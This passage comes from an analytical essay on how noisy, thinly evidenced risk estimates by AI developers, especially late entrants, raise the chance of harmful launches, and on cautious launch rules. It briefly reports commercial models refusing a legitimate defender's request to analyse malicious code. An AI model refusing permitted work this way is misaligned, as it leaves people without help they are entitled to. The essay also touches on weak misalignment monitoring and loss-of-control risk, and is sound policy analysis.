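Finally, an outsider in an offshore auction could tell which companies were better informed. The government announced who had bid for each tract, so anyone could find out who held the neighbouring lease and therefore probably knew more. Companies also employed scouts to watch where their rivals were conducting surveys. But some companies surveyed tracts they had already rejected, in order to hide which ones they wanted.

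AI developers have no equally clear sign of who knows most about a particular danger. A large company may have thoroughly tested a model's knowledge of biology but hardly tested its behaviour in long autonomous tasks, while a smaller rival has done the opposite. Published risk reports help, but they leave out much of the evidence. The experiments with insiders suggest that even identifying the best-informed company wouldn't by itself make a developer cautious enough.

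Developers can often see that a rival has held back before they decide, an advantage that outsiders in a sealed auction lacked. But an outsider could express doubt by bidding less, which also reduced its loss if it won. A developer can similarly release a model to a few customers first or restrict what the model can do. If it publishes the model's weights instead, it can't limit the damage this way afterwards.

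Developers probably do learn to correct for noise in their estimates of common, minor harms. If a model often gives users bad medical advice or writes insecure code, its developer will hear about it quickly, and may lose customers or face lawsuits. Developers could then be overconfident about rare catastrophes because their judgement has proved reliable on these common failures.

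## Do late entrants have thinner evidence and lower risk estimates?

This argument applies to late entrants and fast followers only if they have thinner evidence and lower risk estimates than the leaders. Published documents support the first claim fairly well, at least for the evidence that companies disclose, but support for the second is weak.

Thin evidence can produce high risk estimates as well as low ones. Poorly informed developers' estimates should vary more than the leaders', and most should be lower than the leaders' only when failures are rare.

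### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. Its publisher is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected public documents up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas.

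One of these areas is risk assessment. The experts looked at a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and whether it ran controlled trials of how much the model helps people cause harm. They also looked at independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws in the model's behaviour. Each expert decided how to weigh these practices, and the institute averaged their grades.

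The table also shows how many of five dangers each company's published tests covered: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation.

| Company | Model assessed | Risk-assessment grade | Dangers tested, out of five | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | 4 | Yes |
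| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | 5 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | 4 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D− | 4 | None reported |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | F | 0 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | 0 | None reported |
| DeepSeek | V4 | F | 0 | None reported |
| Mistral | Large 3 | F | 0 | None reported |

The count understates how far xAI was behind the leaders. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI ran seven kinds of test, compared some of the scores with those of PhD scientists, and had outside groups run more tests. xAI reported results in five subjects, such as genetic cloning and correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Meta's results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fill 56 pages, while xAI's results for Grok 4.1 fill about three. xAI also published nothing on automated AI research, the danger that Anthropic's February risk report focused on.

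A late start may make thin testing more likely, but a company's priorities clearly matter too. The grades don't simply follow the order in which companies started, since Z.ai was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the grades either, because Alibaba is one of China's largest companies.

### What the grades leave out

The experts graded the practices that companies disclosed, and the grades don't measure noise. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor testing from poor disclosure, because companies control what they publish. This matters especially for the Chinese companies, which submit security assessments to regulators and may have less reason to publish voluntary reports.

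The institute found no dangerous-capability tests in Z.ai's published documentation. But in its survey answers, the company reported that it had tested its model for deception or autonomy after fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see how well it could do a dangerous task. OpenAI didn't run this kind of test on GPT-5.5, arguing that testing a version without refusals was enough for a model whose weights it keeps private. Z.ai may therefore have more evidence than its F grade suggests, though outsiders can't check the quality of that evidence.

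A grade also can't be converted into a value of σ, because some of the graded practices, such as trying hard to draw out a model's abilities, mainly reduce bias. A low grade is therefore a sign of both larger random errors and risk estimates that are too low on average.

Thin evidence also does not make a model dangerous. Alibaba and Z.ai disclosed much less than Meta about catastrophic harms, but each received a C− for current harms, compared with Meta's D−. The experts graded current harms as a separate area, considering safety benchmarks and actual incidents.

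### Safety staff and newer documents

Safety teams are even harder to compare. In the survey, only Z.ai gave a number ("10+") for technical staff working mainly on AI safety research. It described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes. Alibaba has safety staff both in the group that builds its Qwen models and in its wider security team.

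The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, but this doesn't show how many it employs or what they do.

Which employees stay can affect a company's risk estimates as much as how many it hires. If worried employees leave or keep quiet, the company's internal estimates will drift towards optimism, and more testing wouldn't necessarily correct that bias. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a former engineer who alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. The leading companies could develop the same bias. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February and had warned about risks.

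xAI has published more since the Grok 4.1 card on which the experts judged it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers malicious use and loss of control, as well as weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The company followed it on June 30 with a new version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which uses the company's new trade name, runs to about 40 pages and includes tests of jailbreaks, weapons requests, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The D− may therefore understate what xAI now discloses.

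But its documents have sometimes come after its launches. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing, despite an earlier international commitment to be open about its risk assessments. A year later, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported another launch without a model card. The company has since published one (SpaceXAI, *Grok 4.5 Model Card*). When a card comes late, outsiders can't check the company's evidence before the launch, though the company may still have had evidence when it made its decision.

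### What companies say about catastrophic risk

The Index also collects statements by company leaders and the ratings that companies gave the models it assessed:

| Company | Leaders on catastrophic risk | Company's rating of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at about 25% | Misalignment risk "very low" |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman once warned of human extinction, but has since become more optimistic | "High" biological capability, below "Critical" |
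| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis wants the world to take AI risk as seriously as climate change | Below its critical capability levels |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has called deception by AI a longer-term, theoretical risk | "Moderate or lower" after safeguards |
| xAI | Elon Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20% | No risk tier |
| Z.ai | Its chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | None found |
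| Alibaba | Leaders rarely discuss it | None found |
| DeepSeek | Leaders rarely discuss it, though a researcher has warned of dangers to society | None found |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch says warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" | None found |

Of the five companies with the lowest grades, only Mistral clearly combines thin published evidence with a low risk estimate. Its chief executive, Mensch, has also argued that discussion of existential risk is ill-defined and has little scientific evidence behind it. Musk's estimate is high by most standards, and Z.ai's chief executive endorsed a stronger restriction than most leaders of better-graded companies have.

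These statements are about AI in general, whereas x in the model is an estimate for one launch. A leader may believe that AI could kill everyone and still think that releasing this year's system would do more good than harm. Musk might believe that the world is safer with his company at the frontier. His high estimate of the overall danger therefore doesn't show whether xAI's x for a particular launch is high or low.

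The statements often don't come from a company's tests either. According to Fortune, Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so the company's tests could at most have modified his view.

The ratings in the last column are closer to x, but only the four companies with the highest grades gave them, so the developers whose estimates matter most for the argument are largely missing. The ratings also use different scales and cover different dangers, so Anthropic's "very low" isn't necessarily lower than Meta's "moderate or lower".

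Companies' actions can also reveal something about their risk estimates. Moonshot, a Chinese fast follower outside the Index, removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot would have had little reason to accept a lower score if it saw no danger in such misuse.

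But the model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement and still released a far more capable hacking tool. The company might also have wanted to satisfy regulators or protect its reputation. The decision is good evidence that a follower can take one danger seriously, but it doesn't show how well Moonshot measured the remaining danger or whether it looked for other dangers.

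### No published estimate

A company that publishes no risk estimate may have tested its model and found little, tested it and found something worrying, or not tested it at all. Counting these companies as optimists because they release models without warning of catastrophe would create a link between thin evidence and low estimates that comes only from how the missing data is treated.

A company that hasn't tested has only its prior to go on, so its corrected estimate equals its prior mean. This is the same as letting the noise, σ, grow without limit. The company launches if its prior mean is above zero, whatever the true value of this launch.

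Relying on a favourable prior with no tests can be worse than taking very noisy tests at face value. Under the naive rule, even a developer with extremely noisy tests makes a given harmful launch at most half the time. A developer with no tests makes it every time if its prior is favourable and never if its prior is unfavourable. A company that has already released several models without a visible disaster probably expects the next one to be fine.

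In the same group of five, with four well-informed developers and a launch with V* = −2, the chance of a wrong launch is 54% if the fifth developer has no tests and is equally likely to have a favourable or an unfavourable prior. The chance is 32% if the fifth follows the naive rule with σ = 3. A developer's prior also carries over from one launch to the next, so a developer that is too optimistic about the first will probably be too optimistic about the second.

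### Well-informed optimists

Some people who know a great deal about AI are very optimistic about it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. The Future of Life Institute names him and Mark Zuckerberg as the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns among the major companies. Neither ignorance of the technology nor working at a small, thinly staffed company easily explains LeCun's optimism.

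In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026, and compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present or past facts, although such facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments.

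One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside them and other AI systems helping to contain failures. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and can modify themselves, and he thinks a failure on that scale would leave no second chance.

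Testing a current model more thoroughly would do little to settle this dispute. Two companies that ran identical tests could still reach opposite conclusions if one was led by someone like LeCun and the other by someone like Yampolskiy. This fits Armstrong's point that conclusions about tail risks depend heavily on an assessor's theoretical model. But the podcast guests were mostly discussing AI in general, and facts may matter more when a safety team assesses one model. The study also covers only the reasoning people expressed, which may differ from what convinced them.

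Differences in world view can also produce the pattern that the noise argument predicts. A company whose leaders think catastrophe is far-fetched has little reason to pay for a large testing programme. It would then have both thin evidence and a low estimate, but the low estimate would have come first. Mistral could be an example.

Meta's recent history is ambiguous in the same way. After its leadership changed in 2025, the company said more about catastrophic risk and published more tests. Better evidence may have made its leaders more concerned, or the new leaders may already have been more concerned and asked for more evidence. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang, who now leads its superintelligence work, co-wrote a warning that such systems could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons, which favours the second explanation.

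Thin evidence still matters when world views shape risk estimates, because a developer with weak tests is unlikely to discover that its view is wrong about a particular launch. But if world views explain most of the differences in companies' estimates, giving every developer the same tests would narrow those differences less than the noise model suggests.

### Commercial motive

Another explanation is that companies with more to gain from launching persuade themselves, or at least tell others, that the risk is low. A late entrant may feel more pressure to release models quickly because it has fewer customers than its established rivals and has to win customers from them. This pressure would make its risk estimate optimistic even if its tests were perfectly precise.

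A company's motives can also cause its evidence to be thin. A company in a hurry may cut its testing short, and one that doesn't want bad news may avoid the tests most likely to produce it. Thin evidence and low estimates would then occur together without noise causing either. More testing would help only if the company also no longer had a reason to choose convenient tests.

The leading developers have commercial motives too. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Altman has also become more optimistic as OpenAI has grown, which could be because the company has learned more or because it now has more to lose. Several leading companies have also weakened earlier safety pledges.

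A developer's motives can also push its risk estimate up. Mensch argues that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulation that would lock out smaller competitors. If he is right, part of the gap between Mistral's stated view and Anthropic's comes from the leading developers overstating the risk rather than Mistral understating it. But Mensch may be biased too, because his company would benefit from lighter regulation.

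### How noisy are the leaders?

In the model so far, four of the five developers are well informed. But no company received a risk-assessment grade above C+, and the institute's grading scale describes a C as partial assessment with uneven validity and little outside input. None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of whether the assessed model helps people cause harm, or an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI began using GPT-5.5 widely inside the company before its outside testers had finished.

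METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate catastrophic risk from misalignment as low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

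This suggests that even a leader may have a large σ for the most serious dangers, so the gap between leaders and late entrants could be smaller than the grades indicate. It is not evidence that Anthropic is worse informed than its rivals, because Anthropic gave outsiders unusually detailed material to criticise.

Suppose the four leading developers have σ = 2 instead of 1, while the late entrant still has σ = 3. The late entrant's chance of being the most optimistic falls from 37% to 27%, not far above an equal share of 20%. For a launch with V* = −2, the results are as follows:

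| Noise of the four leaders | Wrong launch, fifth developer as noisy as the leaders | Wrong launch, fifth developer has σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 11% | 32% |
| σ = 2 | 58% | 63% |

The noisy late entrant almost triples the danger if the leaders are well informed, but adds only about five percentage points to an already high danger if the leaders are poorly informed too. METR's criticism therefore weakens the case for singling out late entrants, but it also implies that the overall danger is higher.

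### Telling noise from bias, motive and world view

Two teams at the same company could measure noise by assessing the same model with their own tests, without seeing each other's results. If each team's estimate has noise with standard deviation σ, the differences between their estimates will have a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Colleagues share some errors, which cancel out in the differences, so this method would give a lower limit on the noise. Repeating it at several companies would show whether late entrants are noisier.

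Each company mostly rates its own model, so a low risk rating may reflect a safer model rather than a more optimistic company. Companies could also assess each other's models. Open-weight models are the easiest to start with, because any developer can run them.

When several companies rate the same launches, counting how often each one is the most pessimistic would help distinguish noise from bias. In a group of five, a developer with σ = 3 and no bias should be the most pessimistic 37% of the time. A developer with σ = 1 that is one unit too optimistic on average should be the most pessimistic only about 5% of the time. Over ten independent launches, the noisy developer has about a 1% chance of never being the most pessimistic, compared with about 62% for the biased one. Counting how often each is the most optimistic is much less informative because the expected rates are closer, at 37%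 and 49%.

That comparison can't separate motive from world view, since either could make a company consistently optimistic. Motive should make a company rate its own models as safer than rivals' models with similar test results, while a general belief that AI is safe should lower its risk estimates for every model. Anonymous estimates from the company's safety staff would also help. If these were much higher than the official estimate, the company's leaders would have to explain the difference.

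A company could reveal its world view by recording, before testing begins, its risk estimate and the results that would change it. If two companies' estimates started far apart and stayed far apart after both companies saw the same extensive results, noise in their tests could not be the reason for the disagreement.

None of these comparisons would show directly whether an estimate of catastrophic risk was right. Companies could also forecast outcomes they can observe within months, such as how often users will get past a model's safeguards or how many serious incidents will occur. Consistent errors in one direction would suggest bias, at least about common failures.

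## What changes when a late entrant reaches the frontier?

A developer's noise does little harm while its models are too weak to be dangerous. If everything it could release is worth about +3, a misjudgement can at worst delay a useful product. Once it can build a model with a dangerous capability, some of its possible launches have a negative V*, and the same errors can lead to a harmful launch.

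Its arrival also adds another estimate to the group. Suppose four well-informed developers (σ = 1) follow the naive rule, and each could make a launch with V* = −2. The chance that somebody makes it rises as more developers become able to:

| Number of new arrivals | Arrivals are well informed (σ = 1) | Arrivals are noisy (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 32% |
| 2 | 13% | 49% |
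| 3 | 15% | 62% |
| 4 | 17% | 72% |

One noisy entrant adds more danger than four careful ones. The table is based on the assumption that errors are independent, so an entrant that copies the leaders' tests, and with them some of their errors, would probably add less.

Many dangers depend on whether a developer has passed a fixed level of capability, not on how close it is to the leaders. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help a novice make a pathogen, that level stays the same as the leaders advance, and a follower that keeps improving will eventually pass it even if it lags. The number of developers able to make a given dangerous launch therefore tends to grow.

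### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public proprietary model to reach the same score and the open-weight model's release. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Earlier releases fell in the same range, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

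Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 is a successor to GLM-5, for which Z.ai had published no dangerous-capability tests.

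Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune their models to questions that anyone can read. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months, so on that measure the lag has grown slightly.

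All these figures compare public models. As Raschka points out, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The figures also leave out late entrants that don't publish their weights.

### Why a follower might add little

A follower that is four months behind mostly launches capabilities that better-informed developers have already launched. If such a capability is harmful, the public is already exposed to it, and a second source makes little difference. If it is safe, the follower's weak tests don't matter. The follower has also seen four months of public use, and may learn more from that than from its own tests. On this view, a follower's misjudgements add little to the danger, however noisy its estimates are.

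Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Hall reports his argument in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

This objection covers most launches in the model. With the usual spread of values (mean zero, standard deviation one) and four well-informed leaders following the naive rule, 80% of the possible launches will be made by at least one leader. A follower with σ = 3 affects whether a capability gets out only for the 20% that all four leaders reject, and it would go ahead with about 35% of those.

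However, as the comparison with offshore leases showed, about 95% of the launches that only the follower makes are harmful. The objection therefore holds for a typical launch but not for one that every leader has declined to make. It also assumes that the follower's model is no more dangerous than the leader's and that nobody could have withdrawn the leader's model, and either assumption can be wrong.

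### Equal capability, different safeguards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it and whether it is willing to withhold the model. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that careful developers are different, but equally capable models can clearly differ in what they will do.

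When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, it first tried commercial American models, according to Hall. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model. The refusals hindered a legitimate defender in this case, but an attacker could make the same switch.

A leader's safe launch is evidence about the leader's own model with its safeguards in place. Suppose that model has a value of +1, while an equally capable model without safeguards has a value of −2. A follower could see months of harmless use of the first model and wrongly conclude that the second is safe too.

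The difference matters even more for loss of control. A follower trains its model with its own data and methods, and that model may acquire aims that the leader's model doesn't have. Months of public use of the leader's model provide little evidence about whether this has happened. The software around a model matters too, because a model that can run code or open files can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

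### Open weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Such an order would be much less effective if thousands of people had already downloaded a model's weights. Users of open weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

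A noisy estimate does more harm when the developer publishes the model's weights. After a launch, a developer learns quickly from real use, so even one that tested very little may soon have good evidence of the risk. A developer that hosts its model can act on that evidence by withdrawing it, but one that has published the weights effectively can't. Suppose two developers make the same mistaken estimate, and each releases a model that does one unit of damage a month. If the first hosts its model and withdraws it after two months, the total damage is two units. If the second publishes the weights and they stay in use for two years, the total is 24.

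For the same reason, an open release can matter even if a leader launched the same capability months earlier. Once the follower publishes its weights, a government can no longer remove the capability from public use by stopping a few companies.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral defends open weights by saying that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. It also calls open, independently scrutinised models a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Outside scrutiny bears directly on noise because it can correct a poor risk estimate, and it may also help defenders and improve later releases. But most of it comes after the weights are public, too late to change the decision to publish them.

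### When the leaders hold back

Leading developers don't release everything they build. In April 2026, Anthropic described a model called Mythos that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute lists Mythos among the systems that companies considered too consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public.

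A follower that reached the level of Mythos and released its model without such restrictions would have been the first to do so. If the lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities applied to Mythos, open-weight models would have reached its April level in October or November. The lag could be longer for Mythos because its hacking ability was an unusually large advance.

Restraint by the leaders also shortens the follower's lag. If they withhold their new models for longer than the lag, the follower's next release will be the most capable model available to the public. With a lag like Kimi's, they would have to withhold them for only about two months.

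The lag is still useful if defenders use it. When a restricted model finds flaws in software, companies can fix many of them before a follower's model can find them. But defences against a new pathogen usually take much longer than a few months.

How much a follower adds therefore depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | What a follower adds after a leader's launch |
|---|---|
| Effects of ordinary use, such as job losses or cheating in exams | Little, beyond lower prices and wider access |
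| Cyberattacks | A lot if its safeguards are weaker or removable, but less if defenders have already fixed the flaws |
| Biological weapons | A lot if the leaders' models refuse to help and the follower's doesn't, especially with open weights |
| Loss of control | A separate risk with each newly trained model |

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

A follower's launch may also change what the leaders do, because it is some evidence that the capability is safe. Leaders should give this evidence little weight. For example, a well-informed leader with an estimate of −1 and the usual prior (mean zero, τ = 1) has a corrected estimate of −0.5. Learning that a developer with σ = 3 has launched under the naive rule raises this only to about −0.35, whereas a launch by another well-informed developer would raise it to about −0.06.

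The leader's safety rules may change, because some policies let a company relax its requirements when a rival acts less carefully. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

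OpenAI attached three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions would prevent a simple race to match the least careful company, but the third requires very little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

The condition about overall risk also applies to one company at a time. Suppose four leaders had the same clause and each regarded a 10% increase in risk as meaningful. If each relaxed its safeguards enough to add 6%, all four would meet the condition, yet together they would add 24%.

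A rival's launch can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers four things, including the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this separately in public, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

In the model, relaxing requirements means lowering the threshold for a launch. Suppose a noisy follower makes a launch with V* = −2, and each of four well-informed leaders responds by lowering its own threshold from zero to −1. The chance that at least one of them makes a similar launch rises from 9% to 50%, even though their estimates haven't changed. If each AI model carries its own risk, as with loss of control, the first mistaken launch has made another more likely.

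Leaders may react this way even without a written clause. In the race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models, a catastrophe harms every developer equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares launching first with launching second. This result depends on the first developer taking nearly the whole prize. Today's market doesn't look like that. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. The pressure to launch first is therefore probably weaker than the model implies, at least for current products.

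### Weakened pledges to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. It quotes the wording before and after:

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
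| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level | "Develop with Mitigations" |

OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches its critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind first weakened its pledge by writing that its response "may involve" a pause, then removed the commitment.

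Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the outside reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the reviewers' opinion that the changes have undermined safety policies across the industry. It matters less as a reason to doubt the changes themselves, since anyone can compare the policies.

The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the wording of the company's commitment to delay. Both that version and the July version have an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Under the new wording, shown in the table, the commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A late entrant could therefore end the commitment just by catching up, before it had launched anything dangerous.

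According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. A strict pledge can therefore bias the risk estimate it depends on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

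Anthropic can also justify a launch by pointing to what rivals are doing and arguing that its own model adds little to the existing risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This lets people outside management object, but they would be judging the risk added by one company's launch, which may look small even when the combined risk is large.

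The weaker wording doesn't establish that OpenAI or Anthropic has used a rival's conduct to justify a launch. OpenAI would have to announce any formal use of its clause, so that should be easy to detect. Anthropic's policy calls for an analysis of competitors and added risk in each risk report, every three to six months, and outsiders would have to judge from these reports how much a rival's conduct had influenced a launch.

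In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. No company has promised to stop first. If a pause requires every frontier developer to agree, the most optimistic one can prevent it by refusing, and each new developer with a noisy risk estimate makes a refusal more likely.

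## Which launch rules stop thin evidence from passing as safety?

A launch rule can apply to one developer at a time, whereas a pause works only if every frontier developer agrees to it. The naive rule treats an estimate of +1 the same way whether the developer ran 50 tests or 5,000. A safer rule would require a higher estimate from a developer with less evidence.

### Launching on a cautious bound

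Under a **cautious-bound rule**, a developer subtracts a margin for noise from its estimate and launches only if the result is still above zero. With a margin of 1.645σ, it launches only when

x > 1.645σ.

A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. If V* is exactly zero, the developer therefore has a 5% chance of launching, and if V* is below zero the chance is smaller. This limit holds however noisy the developer is, because the margin grows in proportion to the noise. For any V*,

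P(launch) = Φ(V*/σ − 1.645).

A well-informed developer (σ = 1) needs an estimate above about 1.6, and a noisy one (σ = 3) needs an estimate above about 4.9.

| True value of the launch | σ = 1, naive rule | σ = 1, cautious bound | σ = 3, naive rule | σ = 3, cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* = −2 | 2% | 0.01% | 25% | 1% |
| V* = 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| V* = +2 | 98% | 64% | 75% | 16% |
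| V* = +5 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |

In the group of four well-informed developers and one noisy one, the chance of a wrong launch falls from 32% to about 1% at V* = −2 and from 68% to 4% at V* = −1.

The 5% limit applies to each developer separately. If five developers all use the rule and V* is zero, the chance that at least one of them launches is 23%. To keep the whole group's chance at 5%, each developer would need a margin of about 2.3σ.

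The rule's advantage over the corrections a rational developer might make by itself is that it doesn't depend on a prior. When V* = −2, a noisy developer that expected launches to be worth +1 launched 99% of the time, even after shrinking its estimate correctly. Under the cautious bound, it would launch 1% of the time. A developer that has run no tests has no estimate to subtract the margin from, so it can't launch.

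Because the rule doesn't depend on priors, it doesn't give the best average result. With the usual prior (mean zero, τ = 1), the best thresholds for this group were about 1 for the well-informed developers and 12 for the noisy one. The cautious bound is stricter than these thresholds for the well-informed developers and more lenient for the noisy one. But a regulator could apply it without knowing anyone's prior or how rivals decide.

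### What the rule costs

The rule also blocks good launches. At V* = +2, the noisy developer's chance of going ahead falls from 75% to 16%. The public loses little if better-informed developers can release the same capability, since at least one of the five still launches about 99% of the time. The loss is greater for smaller benefits. At V* = +1, all five hold back 27% of the time, which almost never happened under the naive rule. If only the noisy developer can make a launch worth +2, the public misses it 84% of the time.

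A developer can recover much of this loss by testing more. Nine times as much independent evidence would reduce its σ from 3 to 1 and raise its chance of making a launch worth +2 from 16% to 64%. Under the naive rule, the same evidence would raise that chance only from 75% to 98%. A developer that believes in its model therefore has a much stronger reason to test it under the cautious bound.

Regulators could also choose a smaller margin, such as 0.84σ, which limits the chance of a wrong launch to 20%. The noisy developer would then go ahead with 43% of launches worth +2 and 7% of those worth −2. This margin might be reasonable for a model that the developer hosts and can withdraw. Open weights call for a larger margin, because the developer can't undo a mistake.

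A developer that hosts its model can also start with a few customers, count the failures, and expand access once the evidence meets the bound. This works for common, minor harms, but not for a danger whose first occurrence would be a catastrophe.

### Counting clean tests

For failure counts, the equivalent rule is to launch only if the upper limit on the failure rate is below the highest acceptable rate. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 clean tests to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one test fails, the developer needs about 470 tests in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

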